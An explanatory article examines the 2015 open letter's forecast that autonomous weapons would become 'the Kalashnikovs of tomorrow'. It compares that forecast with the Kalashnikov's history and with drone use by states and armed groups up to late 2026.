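# The claim that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow"

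## What did the 2015 letter claim?

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that "autonomous weapons will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics researchers published it that July to urge governments to ban weapons that pick and attack their own targets. They expected that once a major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, the weapons would become as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov, the Soviet assault rifle used in wars around the world. The institute, a Boston-based organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, helped to organise the letter and hosts it.

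### Who wrote it and who signed it

The idea for the letter came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), a republished NPR report. Communications of the ACM (2015) named him as one of the primary authors. In April 2015 he had addressed diplomats in Geneva at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The American and British delegations disliked what he said. Russell (2022) recalled that treaty supporters among AI researchers then saw they "would need more than PowerPoint presentations". In Motherboard's *Thousands of Scientists Say We Need a Global Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, similarly said that conversations with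 people in the negotiations had convinced the organisers that support from scientists, not just humanitarian groups, would help.

Russell and Walsh announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. Common Dreams (2015) and many other outlets had reported it the day before. The institute's web page gives a publication date of 9 February 2016, which is not the date of the letter.

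The letter gained signatures over time, so published counts differ. AP's *Say no to Skynet* (2015) reported 700 researchers and more than 600 other experts on 28 July. A day later Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the institute, reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). Walsh's *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015) put the number of researchers above 2,700 by 14 August. An update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) gives 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others as of 15 January 2016. By spring 2022 Russell put the figures at 4,667 and nearly 27,000. The institute's page now shows 34,378 signatures in all.

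Among the signatories, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky drew most of the media attention. The letter's standing within the field owed more to Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, along with 21 of his staff and at least 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations.

Russell told Communications of the ACM that the letter urged a ban but did not bind signatories beyond that; a signatory could in theory work on AI weapons for national defence while arguing for a treaty. In the same article, another signatory, the arms control scholar Mark Gubrud, dismissed the threat from small actors and said the danger lay with the great powers. The thousands of signatures are good evidence that AI researchers supported a ban, but weaker evidence that all of them expected terrorists to get the weapons.

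### What counted as an autonomous weapon

The signatories defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Their example was an armed quadcopter (a small four-rotor drone) that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, reasoning that humans make all the targeting decisions for those.

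Russell likes to explain the difference through chess. Programmers write a chess program, but the program chooses its own moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. Russell wrote that an autonomous weapon likewise acts on information from its camera that the operator did not have when sending it out. The difference therefore depends on who or what chose the target, not on whether a pilot was steering. A drone that flies a programmed route has no pilot steering it, but a person can still have chosen its target.

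| Kind of drone | Who or what steers | Who or what chooses the target | Place in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | A person, over a radio or video link | A person | Outside, by name |
| Pre-programmed | Software, to fixed coordinates | A person, before launch | No mention, but outside by the same reasoning as cruise missiles |
| Autonomous | Software | Software, using criteria that people set | The letter's subject |

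Real weapons don't fit neatly into these rows. Terminal guidance, for instance, is onboard software that steers a drone through the last stretch to its target. If a person picked that target, the drone falls outside the definition, however advanced the software. Walsh conceded to Communications of the ACM that there were "many shades of grey" and that "fire and forget" sounded a lot like autonomy. He said the letter was deliberately vague to leave diplomats room to bargain.

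The signatories also wanted a ban narrower than their definition, covering "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Walsh did not object to the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, did not think offensive weapons could be kept separate from defensive ones. He argued in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* that defending against a swarm of small armed drones would take another swarm, and that whether the defending swarm's software looks for machines or for people is "a matter of detail". The letter does not define "offensive" in a way that would settle the point.

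### The argument, step by step

Most of the reasoning sits in a few sentences of the second paragraph. Spread out, it goes like this:

1. A major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons.
2. A global arms race becomes "virtually inevitable".
3. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials.
4. They therefore become cheap and ubiquitous, and all significant military powers can mass-produce them.
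5. In time, some reach the black market.
6. Terrorists, dictators who want tighter control of their people, and warlords intent on ethnic cleansing acquire them.
7. The weapons are ideal for assassinating people, destabilising nations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group.
8. An AI arms race would therefore not benefit humanity, and a ban should prevent it.

The letter describes an arms race whose "endpoint" is that autonomous weapons become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It then explains how this would happen, in sentences about materials, mass production and the black market.

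The letter's argument starts with a condition that governments seem to have met. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) counted at least six states researching, developing and testing fully autonomous weapons. By 2022, he counted more than a dozen.

The claim about raw materials is a premise that anyone could check in 2015. It is hard to dispute, but it does not establish that the weapons would be easy to make, since a weapon can be made of ordinary materials and still require skill, factories and working software. The Register's *Hawking, Musk, Woz (and others): Robots will kill us all* (2015) made this objection before the letter's formal launch. It pointed out that various missiles had been selecting their own targets for decades without becoming cheap or common, which it credited to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international pact that restricts trade in weapons technology. The example does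 not refute the signatories' forecast, because they had in mind small quadcopters, which cost far less than missiles, but it does show that autonomy alone is not enough to make a weapon spread.

Another premise of the letter is that autonomous weapons are well suited to murder and repression, though in 2015 this rested on reasoning rather than experience. Tegmark explained to Motherboard that an attacker could strike anonymously and at no personal risk, and that a dictator could wipe out a minority even if his troops were unwilling to do it.

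The arms race, mass production, the black market and the new owners are all predictions. By late 2026 people can check them against production figures, prices, seizures and attacks. But they cannot declare the last two false, because the signatories wrote only that it was "a matter of time". One well-documented sale to a terrorist group would confirm the forecast, while ten years without one only makes it look slower or less likely. Dictators, unlike the others on the list, control governments and can buy or build weapons openly, so they hardly need a black market.

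The letter gave a rough date only for feasibility, saying that deployment would be possible "within years, not decades". This was contested. Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners were talking of 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". Walsh told Motherboard it would take less than a decade. In 2022 Russell wrote that such weapons existed and that armed forces were already using them in some conflicts. He is a campaigner on the issue, but the feasibility claim was also fairly easy to meet. In the week of the letter's launch, he told NPR that sentry guns in Korea's Demilitarized Zone already had an automatic mode in which they could fire without human approval. A working weapon of this kind would confirm the feasibility claim but would not show whether such weapons would become cheap and widespread.

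The call for a ban is a judgement about what governments should do, and it depends on the further claim that a ban would work. The signatories supported that claim with precedents, including the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers.

### How the organisers explained the comparison

Walsh defended the letter in print through much of 2015, and his articles show what he took the Kalashnikov line to mean. In his launch piece for The Conversation, he accepted that a ban would not stop terrorists from wanting autonomous weapons, but wrote that "they'll have to develop the technology themselves" because nobody would be selling it. This argument about supply holds only if terrorists would otherwise get the weapons from arms makers who produce them for states. Tegmark made the same argument more bluntly. He told Motherboard that once a big military power went ahead,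 "everybody's going to have them", but that Boko Haram and ISIS were "way too incompetent" to build their own, so there was still time to act.

A few days after the launch, the philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless". Walsh replied in The Conversation in August, going through Galliott's four objections and then complaining that none of them addressed the main argument, about where an arms race ends. He wrote that anyone against a ban should say what endpoint they proposed instead.

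By October, Walsh was putting more weight on who would eventually own the weapons. In *Why we should ban killer robots* (2015), he warned that terrorists and rogue nations "are sure to use them against us". Six days later, in CNN's *The rise of the killer robots* (2015), he argued that the weapons would proliferate because they would be cheap, pointing to the falling price of drones, and because they would be easy to make, "at least crudely". That last point is in tension with what he had written in July. If amateurs can build a crude version, they don't need one to leak from a state, which is the only route the letter describes, and a ban on manufacturers does less good.

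Russell thought the comparison too mild. In January 2016, he wrote that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only with a million soldiers to carry them and more or less a whole nation-state to support the soldiers. A million autonomous weapons would need just a few people to acquire and program them. The rifle works as a comparison for how easily people might get the weapons, but Russell compared the damage they might do to that of weapons of mass destruction.

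### What the press made of it

*Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (Pattillo, 2015) lists 1,821 articles about the four-paragraph letter, in some 40 languages. The Financial Times backed a ban. Britain's Ministry of Defence told the BBC that its personnel would always take part in the decision to release a weapon. Much of the coverage also misrepresented the letter, and some of the errors are still repeated.

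The most common mistake is to attribute the Kalashnikov line to Musk or Hawking. Pattillo's list shows how that happened. RT's headline put the phrase "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" before the names Hawking, Musk and Wozniak, and the Mirror attributed to Hawking himself the claim that "racist killer robots" could carry out ethnic cleansing. CBS News' *Hawking, Musk* attributed another of the letter's sentences to the two men in its headline, but credited the letter in the article. Both men were scientific advisers to the institute, and Musk had given it $10 million that January, but for this letter they were two signatories among thousands. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, reported that Musk also signed a separate letter to the United Nations in August 2017, which had 116 signatories.

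In the letter, autonomous weapons come out of an arms race that a major military power sets off. Another misreading is that terrorists or lone inventors would create them, and careless quotation is partly responsible. Common Dreams quoted the Kalashnikov line and the black market sentence but cut the sentence between them, about major powers and mass production. The Guardian's *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking urge ban on warfare AI and autonomous weapons* (2015) mentioned the arms race in its own words but began its quotation at "the endpoint", leaving the condition about a major military power outside the quotation marks, and then added a sentence that comes earlier in the letter. The Next Web's *The Artificial Intelligence AK-47* (2015) opens with the same rearranged passage, and its writer then imagined a modern Mikhail Kalashnikov, an individual inventor with a 3D printer, already at work somewhere.

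Insurgents who fly an ordinary hobby drone into a target are using a weapon that the letter explicitly excludes, so their success does not fulfil the letter's prediction. Some reporters made this distinction at the time. Huddleston (2015), in *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*, contrasted the letter's quadcopters with existing drones under human remote control. The two are easy to confuse because people also compare ordinary drones with the Kalashnikov, and did so before 2015. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime traces one such comparison to 2010, when the British politician Denis MacShane called for a European drone capability that, like the rifle, would be "robust, simple to make and easy to use".

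## Would autonomous weapons spread the way the Kalashnikov did?

MacShane's description fits the Kalashnikov but does not explain why the rifle spread almost everywhere. Other assault rifles are nearly as simple to handle but have remained far less common, as the Small Arms Survey noted in *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007). The Kalashnikov spread because governments built it by the million, gave it to their allies and then lost track of it.

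### How the rifle spread

Soviet legend credited the rifle to Mikhail Kalashnikov, a wounded tank commander with little schooling, but C. J. Chivers, a war correspondent and author of the rifle's history *The Gun*, described it as "the result of state process and collective work" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Book review*, 2010). Stalin thought the rifle gave his army an edge and kept it even from his allies. He helped arm North Korea for the Korean War, but not with Kalashnikovs. The rifle first appeared abroad in 1956, during the Hungarian uprising, when newspapers around the world printed a photograph of an insurgent holding one. This account comes from *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of a book by the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin.

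Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, saw the rifle as something to trade with. The rouble had no value abroad, and Kalashnikovs became, in Cronin's words, "a form of global Soviet currency". When Stalin died in 1953, only the city of Izhevsk made complete rifles. Chinese factories started three years later, and North Korea, Egypt and the Warsaw Pact countries followed, according to a review of Chivers's book in Bookforum. Yugoslavia worked out how to make the rifle without Soviet help. Moscow also gave rifles to almost anyone who might advance its aims. The countries that made the rifles "lost custody of them, and then control", Chivers wrote in a passage quoted in Newsday's *The Gun*.

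Rifles left government stockpiles in two main ways. Some governments armed rebels in a rival neighbouring country. Others lost rifles to corrupt officers who sold them, or to looters, as in Albania in 1997 and Iraq in 2003. In Iraq a Kalashnikov cost $80 to $150 before the invasion and $50 to $80 after the army collapsed. By 2006 Iraqis were paying $400 to $800 because so many wanted one.

Owners can resell a diverted rifle again and again during its working life, which the Small Arms Survey assumed to be up to 50 years. Soviet designers meant the Kalashnikov for soldiers wearing gloves in the Arctic, and children can use it too. In the WRVO interview *The AK-47* (2010), Chivers called it "almost intuitive" to take apart, though "mediocre" at longer ranges.

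Nobody has an exact count of Kalashnikovs. The Small Arms Survey estimated that the Kalashnikov family accounted for 50 to 100 million of roughly 875 million firearms worldwide. WRVO cited a World Bank estimate of 100 million out of 500 million in its introduction to the Chivers interview.

Prices are better documented. In *Weaponomics*, the economist Phillip Killicoat built the first price index for the Kalashnikov from field reports and journalists' accounts. The Small Arms Survey's version has 326 observations from 115 countries between 1986 and 2005. The average price was $471, but it was $156 in Africa, $869 in the Middle East and $927 in Western Europe. A Chinese factory could make a copy for about $40. Killicoat's statistical analysis found that rifles cost more where officials enforced the law well, and less where neighbouring countries spent heavily on their armed forces, presumably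 because some of those weapons crossed the border. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which many people blame for flooding the world with rifles, had no clear effect on prices once he allowed for other factors, though this finding is tentative because he had only 45 observations from before the collapse.

This history supports the letter's order of events. A major power developed the weapon, factories turned it out in huge numbers, and insurgents and warlords got it later. But the black market mattered less than the letter suggests, because governments handed over so many rifles on purpose. Stalin held the rifle back for years, and it spread after Khrushchev decided otherwise, so its spread was not inevitable from the start. If autonomous weapons follow the same path, a militia is at least as likely to get them from a government that favours it as from a smuggler.

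### Four weapons compared

The table extends the letter's contrast with nuclear weapons to the rifle and to small drones of the kind the signatories had in mind.

| | Nuclear weapon | Kalashnikov | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | None | None, but it needs a capable computer chip |
| Factory | A large state programme | An arms factory | Commercial electronics plants and workshops | The same, plus software developers |
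| Ease of copying | Very hard | Easy for a state with a factory | Fairly easy | Software is easy to copy, hard to adapt |
| Skill to use | Specialist forces | Very little | A trained pilot | Little at launch, a lot beforehand |
| Upkeep | Constant and expert | Very little | Regular changes to keep up with jamming | Regular retraining and testing of software |
| Countermeasures | Limited missile defence | Cover and armour | Jamming, gunfire, nets | Gunfire, nets and decoys; jamming the control link does nothing if there isn't one |

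Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by monitoring the supply of uranium and plutonium. The closest equivalent for an autonomous drone is its chip, which is much harder to control. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report from Ukraine, Kramer (2026) described Russian drones carrying an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told him that it sells the product to "students, developers and startups". The company does not sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. So the letter was right that autonomous weapons require no rare ingredient.

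Software could provide a different kind of control, because a manufacturer that stays connected to its product can in principle trace it or switch it off. Alfred Nobel had no idea who used his dynamite once he had sold it. But drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent location data back to the manufacturer on every flight, as Jennifer Spindel, a reviewer in the roundtable, noted. Such tracking would not help much with a weapon designed to work without a connection, and neither would a remote off switch.

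### A hundred rifles, a hundred drones

The biggest difference from the rifle is that autonomous weapons don't each need a person to operate them, which makes the letter's forecast more alarming. To fire a hundred rifles at once, a warlord needs a hundred fighters. He has to recruit, feed and pay them, and any of them may refuse an order or inform on him. Flying a hundred remotely piloted drones at once also takes about a hundred pilots.

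If five people can prepare and launch a hundred autonomous drones, each person accounts for twenty weapons. A commander with a hundred riflemen must find another hundred people willing to kill to double the attack. With drones, the same five people can launch another hundred if they have enough time. Russell compared autonomous weapons with weapons of mass destruction because the number of people willing to take part would no longer limit the size of an attack.

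The drones may cost more than rifles. At Killicoat's average African price, a hundred rifles cost $15,600 and may last for decades. If each drone's computer costs $300, the computers for a hundred drones cost $30,000, not counting airframes and explosives, and the attack destroys them. But the buyer needs fewer people, which matters most to a group with money and few followers, or to a ruler who doubts his own troops.

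Armies have the same incentive. Kramer reported that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, and an army whose drones need no pilots would not lose people this way. States therefore have good reasons to pay for development work that a small group could not afford.

### Software goes out of date

A Kalashnikov made in 1965 still works just as well against a person in 2026, but the software in an autonomous drone may become outdated much sooner. Developers train it to recognise targets from images, and an enemy can respond with nets, decoys or camouflage. If the drone relies on satellite navigation, the enemy can jam the signal. If it navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, it needs images of the area it will fly over. After each change, people need to gather new data, retrain the software and test it, preferably using reports from the front about what went wrong.

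Some of this work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily pass on in writing or code. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argued in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that war zones spread such knowledge, including how to get past countermeasures. They added that what had spread so far was "human skill, not AI knowledge".

In the drones Kramer describes, Ukrainian examiners found terrain images for the route and code for recognising targets such as propane tanks. A militia on another continent that bought one would have a weapon programmed for a route and targets in Zaporizhzhia. But the computer was not encrypted, so the examiners could read what was on it. A skilled buyer could learn a lot from a single captured drone, and copying software costs almost nothing, whereas Yugoslavia needed a factory to copy the Kalashnikov.

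The objection is also weaker for the attacks that worried the signatories most. People in a market generally don't have jammers or change their defences as soldiers do, so a drone with software too outdated for use at the front could still kill them. Chivers similarly told his interviewer that a rifle's performance against a conventional army was "not the best measure" of it, and that its effect on civilians and at checkpoints mattered more.

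### What it takes to adopt a new weapon

Scholars who study the spread of weapons disagree about how much of this work a small group can skip. Cronin is the most worried. Her *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020) distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons and radar, from open ones that ordinary people can buy and modify. She thinks open technologies spread the way radios and cars did. Her main historical example is dynamite. Nobel tried to control it with patents and his own factories, but competitors produced as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to regulate something that mines and railways needed. Anarchists and revolutionaries found uses for it that armies had overlooked.

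Her other example, the Kalashnikov, fits less well, because it began as a closed technology that governments later opened up. The two histories suggest different routes for autonomous weapons. A state could build the finished weapon and then lose it or give it away, as happened with the rifle; this is the route described in the letter. Or people could assemble weapons from civilian technology without any army building one first, as happened with dynamite. Cheap chips and commercial drones make the second route more plausible for autonomous weapons than it was for rifles.

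Cronin also cites a study of wars in which rebels won 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55% of the time after 1950. She warns that the rifle was not the only cause. Empires were breaking up in those years and the superpowers were funding rebels, so the figures are weak evidence of the rifle's own effect. Deborah Avant, another of the reviewers, objected that Cronin paid too little attention to what technology does for abusive governments. This is a serious gap for anyone testing the letter, because its list includes dictators.

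Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two political scientists, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they examined surveillance drones, armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. France spent about 15 years trying to build a long-range surveillance drone and bought an American one in 2013. Using drones well also takes communications, trained staff and experience. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown*, a 2016 article in The Diplomat, the Gillis compared counting a country's drones to counting its trains without looking at its railways. They also pointed out that Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers.

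Some of their 2016 judgements now look wrong. They cited Turkey's failure to build its own version of the American Predator as evidence that other countries were not catching up, but by 2020 Turkish armed drones were fighting in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. They also wrote that terrorists would get better value from mortars and car bombs, but armed groups have since taken up remotely piloted drones in large numbers.

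The Gillis' point about organisation has held up better. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones were vulnerable to jamming and air defences and still needed expensive support and skilled people. But they looked at drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, so their finding applies only partly to small quadcopters. In Ukraine, small drones under full human control cause most battlefield wounds, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The Gillis had dismissed simple drones too quickly. But both armies in that war have state support, so we can't infer from their success with simple drones how a militia would manage alone.

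Much of the disagreement is about what counts as dangerous spread. The Gillis asked whether drones would change the balance of power between countries, while Cronin asked whether small groups would become more lethal. If a small group used drones to kill a few dozen people in a capital city, that could confirm Cronin's fears and still be consistent with the Gillis' thesis.

In Michael Horowitz's theory, an adopter needs money to buy or build a new weapon and an organisation able to change its recruitment, training and operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of his book. Weapons that require more of either spread more slowly and less widely. The theory is harder to apply to terrorists. Horowitz measured a group's flexibility by its age, but the Gillis replied in H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure.

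Autonomous drones may each cost little but require a skilled organisation to develop and maintain their software. A sponsoring state could train and update the software for an armed group and deliver drones ready to launch, much as the Soviet Union supplied rifles to people who could never have built a factory. Without a sponsor, a group would have to find its own engineers or settle for something crude.

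### Are states building them?

All of this depends on the letter's opening condition, that a major military power pushes ahead. The first case to attract wide attention was in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, the year before, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used armed drones and autonomous weapons, including a Turkish quadcopter called the Kargu-2, against retreating convoys. The panel described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself in that fighting or had killed anybody, although news reports claimed the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

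Ukraine offers much more evidence, most of it about partial autonomy. Terminal guidance is widely used there. Developers have also linked drones through a shared app that lets pilots hand over control or organise closely timed attacks. The New York Times called this a step towards computer-managed swarms, but at the end of 2025 it knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission.

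A claim that emerged in June 2026 would put that milestone earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that in 2024 Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Chasiv Yar with instructions to attack whatever they found. Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He added that his company had not repeated the trial.

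Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Mako observed in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that such claims are hard to check because weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. Ukraine bans its drones from making the final choice to target people, though officials were discussing a looser rule with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. If the account is true, the drones clearly meet the letter's definition, but the demonstration was not very impressive because it took five drones for each soldier killed.

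The physical evidence is better for a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and investigators told Kramer that operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where software was to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drones had cameras but no antennas. In its account of the investigation, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that about six were flying together and none was sending radio signals.

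Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two recovered drones carried its minicomputer. The newspaper did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people, and the interpretation of its code comes from officials and experts in Ukraine, a party to the war. Even on their account this is a borderline case, since a person chose the petrol station and software chose what to hit there. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". It is more autonomous than a drone with only terminal guidance, because nobody had picked the tank, but much less autonomous than one sent to hunt for people across a city.

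Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said his country was testing self-targeting systems in Crimea. Governments are pushing ahead, as the letter predicted, but these are reports of trials, not mass production. Kramer gave a price only for the computer, not the whole weapon, and did not say how many of the weapons Russia has built. The drones that both armies use in bulk still depend on a person to choose the target.

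The spread of autonomous weapons today is more like that of the Kalashnikov in 1953, when one Soviet city made the complete rifle, than in the later years when Moscow was handing it out. But Stalin could keep the rifle secret by guarding a factory, and secrecy is harder now because Russia is building its test weapons around a computer that students can buy.

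## What have armed groups done with drones, and how much of it was autonomous?

Non-state armed groups have used drones to bomb soldiers, air bases and cities. By early December 2026, no well-documented case had emerged of a group using a drone that chose its own target. Pilots flew most of the drones, and most of the others followed programmed routes to places people had picked.

### The first armed drones

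Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia, flew a drone over the Israeli town of Nahariya in 2004 and released a video of the flight. In its 2006 war with Israel it launched at least three more, one of them reportedly carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives, and Israel shot them all down. Iranian officials have acknowledged sharing drone technology with the group. Hezbollah's later drones did more damage. One killed four soldiers at an Israeli army base near Binyamina in October 2024.

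The Islamic State had no sponsor of this kind. It bought commercial drones through front companies and at first used them to scout, including before it captured Syria's Tabqa air base in August 2014. Its fighters then learned to drop grenades and mortar shells from them, and in Mosul they used drone video to guide car bombs through the streets. In October 2016 a drone that Kurdish fighters had brought down near the city exploded as they examined it, killing two of them. A year later the group published footage of a munition from a drone blowing up a Syrian army ammunition depot. In all these operations, people watching a video feed chose the targets.

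On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 homemade drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, ten flying towards the Khmeimim air base and three towards the naval base at Tartus. Russia's Defence Ministry said that its forces shot down seven and took control of the other six, without casualties or damage. It traced the launch to rebel-held Idlib, more than 50 kilometres away. No group claimed the attack, and Moscow hinted that a technically advanced country had helped, which the Pentagon denied. According to the ministry, the drones used satellite navigation to fly to pre-programmed coordinates. Journalists often call this the first drone swarm by an armed group, although the term usually means drones that coordinate with each other, which the ministry did not describe.

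The Houthis, who control northern Yemen, have by far the longest reach of any group discussed here. Iran's Revolutionary Guards gave them designs, technology and training. In 2018 the Houthis claimed to have hit Dubai's airport, about 1,200 kilometres away, with a drone whose range UN experts later put at 1,500 kilometres. By 2024 American military intelligence put the range of the Shahed-136, one of the models Iran supplied to them, at 2,500 kilometres. Houthi drones and missiles killed three people in Abu Dhabi in January 2022, and a drone killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024. The Shahed-136 flies to fixed coordinates that people choose before launch, and it cannot look for another target.

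### Piloted drones spread

Mexican cartels carried out 5 recorded drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues took these figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The cartels mostly used commercial drones, with a pilot choosing where to drop the explosives. In 2025 journalists reported that cartel members had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through goggles showing live video. The Legion did not exist until 2022, so that training cannot explain the early growth in attacks.

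When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, it first used small commercial drones to bomb watchtowers, cameras and communications equipment along the Gaza border. This left Israeli commanders only partly able to see what was happening as Hamas fighters broke through. Hamas also launched 35 longer-range drones of its own design.

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, made drone parts with 3D printers in workshops in Idlib. Its pilots hit tanks and command posts ahead of the ground troops, and its drone brigade killed the head of military security in Hama. Ukrainian intelligence reportedly sent the group about 150 first-person-view drones and some 20 experienced operators to help it fight the Russian-backed government.

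The most detailed recent counts come from West Africa. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, began using drones to attack in September 2023, when its fighters dropped two bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in central Mali. Neither bomb exploded. By mid-November 2026, JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). That count comes from ACLED, a monitoring group that logs individual violent events from news reports, local observers and other sources. Including attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, and its predecessors, the total is 235 attacks in four countries.

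These numbers vary widely by source. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, counted at least 17 armed drone attacks by JNIM and at least 12 by the FLA up to October 2025. Another year of fighting explains part of the difference, but ACLED probably also records small incidents that a researcher working from published accounts would miss.

An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained its members on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies that Ukraine supports illegal armed groups. The separatists first used attack drones about ten months after the course, against Malian and Russian forces at Tinzaouaten. Dass thinks an FLA officer who changed sides in mid-2024 took the skills to JNIM. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish whether JNIM had benefited from the Ukrainian course.

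The two groups attacked the Malian army and its Russian allies together in April 2026, and one drone narrowly missed a jet on an airfield but hit three men. On 28 September JNIM opened an ambush near Niono with drones before its fighters moved in. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) reports that at least four Russians died, but the ground assault may have killed some of them. The Reuters article describes one drone that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle. It was a first-person-view drone, so a pilot could have held the vehicle in view without the targeting software that phrase suggests.

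Islamic State affiliates began using armed drones later. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), one of the two main factions of Boko Haram in northeastern Nigeria, first attacked with armed drones in December 2024, using four that carried improvised grenades. UN experts reported that 13 Islamic State trainers had arrived from the Middle East late that year to help the group obtain, assemble and use drones. ACLED counts 15 ISWAP drone attacks since 2024, but this understates the group's use of drones in larger operations. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that armed drones played a key role in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in October 2025. In Niger, another affiliate killed 64 soldiers in May 2025 in an attack that used one-way drones, though Dass does not say how many of them the drones killed.

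Groups are harder to count than attacks, because "having drones" can mean filming a village with a hobby drone or bombing a barracks. Dass counted countries instead, and found that non-state groups had acquired and used drones in at least nine African countries, from Mali to Mozambique. His count included al-Shabaab in Somalia, which as of October 2025 had used drones only to film and coordinate attacks. The count is a year old and is a minimum for one continent. In October 2026, rebels in Ethiopia, which was not among the nine, reportedly used drones in an attack on Addis Ababa.

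### Shops and states

Armed groups bought most of their short-range drones in shops and got most of their long-range ones from Iran. The drones sent against Khmeimim are a partial exception, since they were apparently built in a workshop, but they flew tens of kilometres, while the Houthis' drones fly more than a thousand. Even the Houthis buy components on the world market, but Iran contributed the harder part, which was proven designs and people who knew how to make them work.

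States have also taught groups to use drones that anyone can buy. The FLA says Ukrainians trained it, but experts told Reuters that its drones were probably commercial models smuggled into the desert. Sponsored groups can also become suppliers. In September 2024 security forces in Puntland, in northern Somalia, arrested seven men smuggling in drones modified to carry explosives. The drones were thought to have come from the Houthis and to be bound for al-Shabaab. Kalashnikovs spread in much the same way, from a government to an ally and then to people the government had no dealings with.

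Leaks from state arsenals, the route described in the letter, have played a smaller part. ISWAP and al-Shabaab have captured some drones from government forces, and at least 31 African countries have acquired drones, so there are more to capture. But these groups could already buy drones in shops. They cannot yet buy finished autonomous weapons that way, so the spread of ordinary drones is only limited evidence of how easily autonomous ones will spread.

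### Has any group used an autonomous weapon?

No public account reliably describes an armed group using a drone that chose its own target. The closest case may be the 2020 fighting in Libya, where militias were among the forces that used Kargu-2 drones. But those militias were fighting for a recognised government with Turkey's help, and it remains unclear whether any of the drones chose a target.

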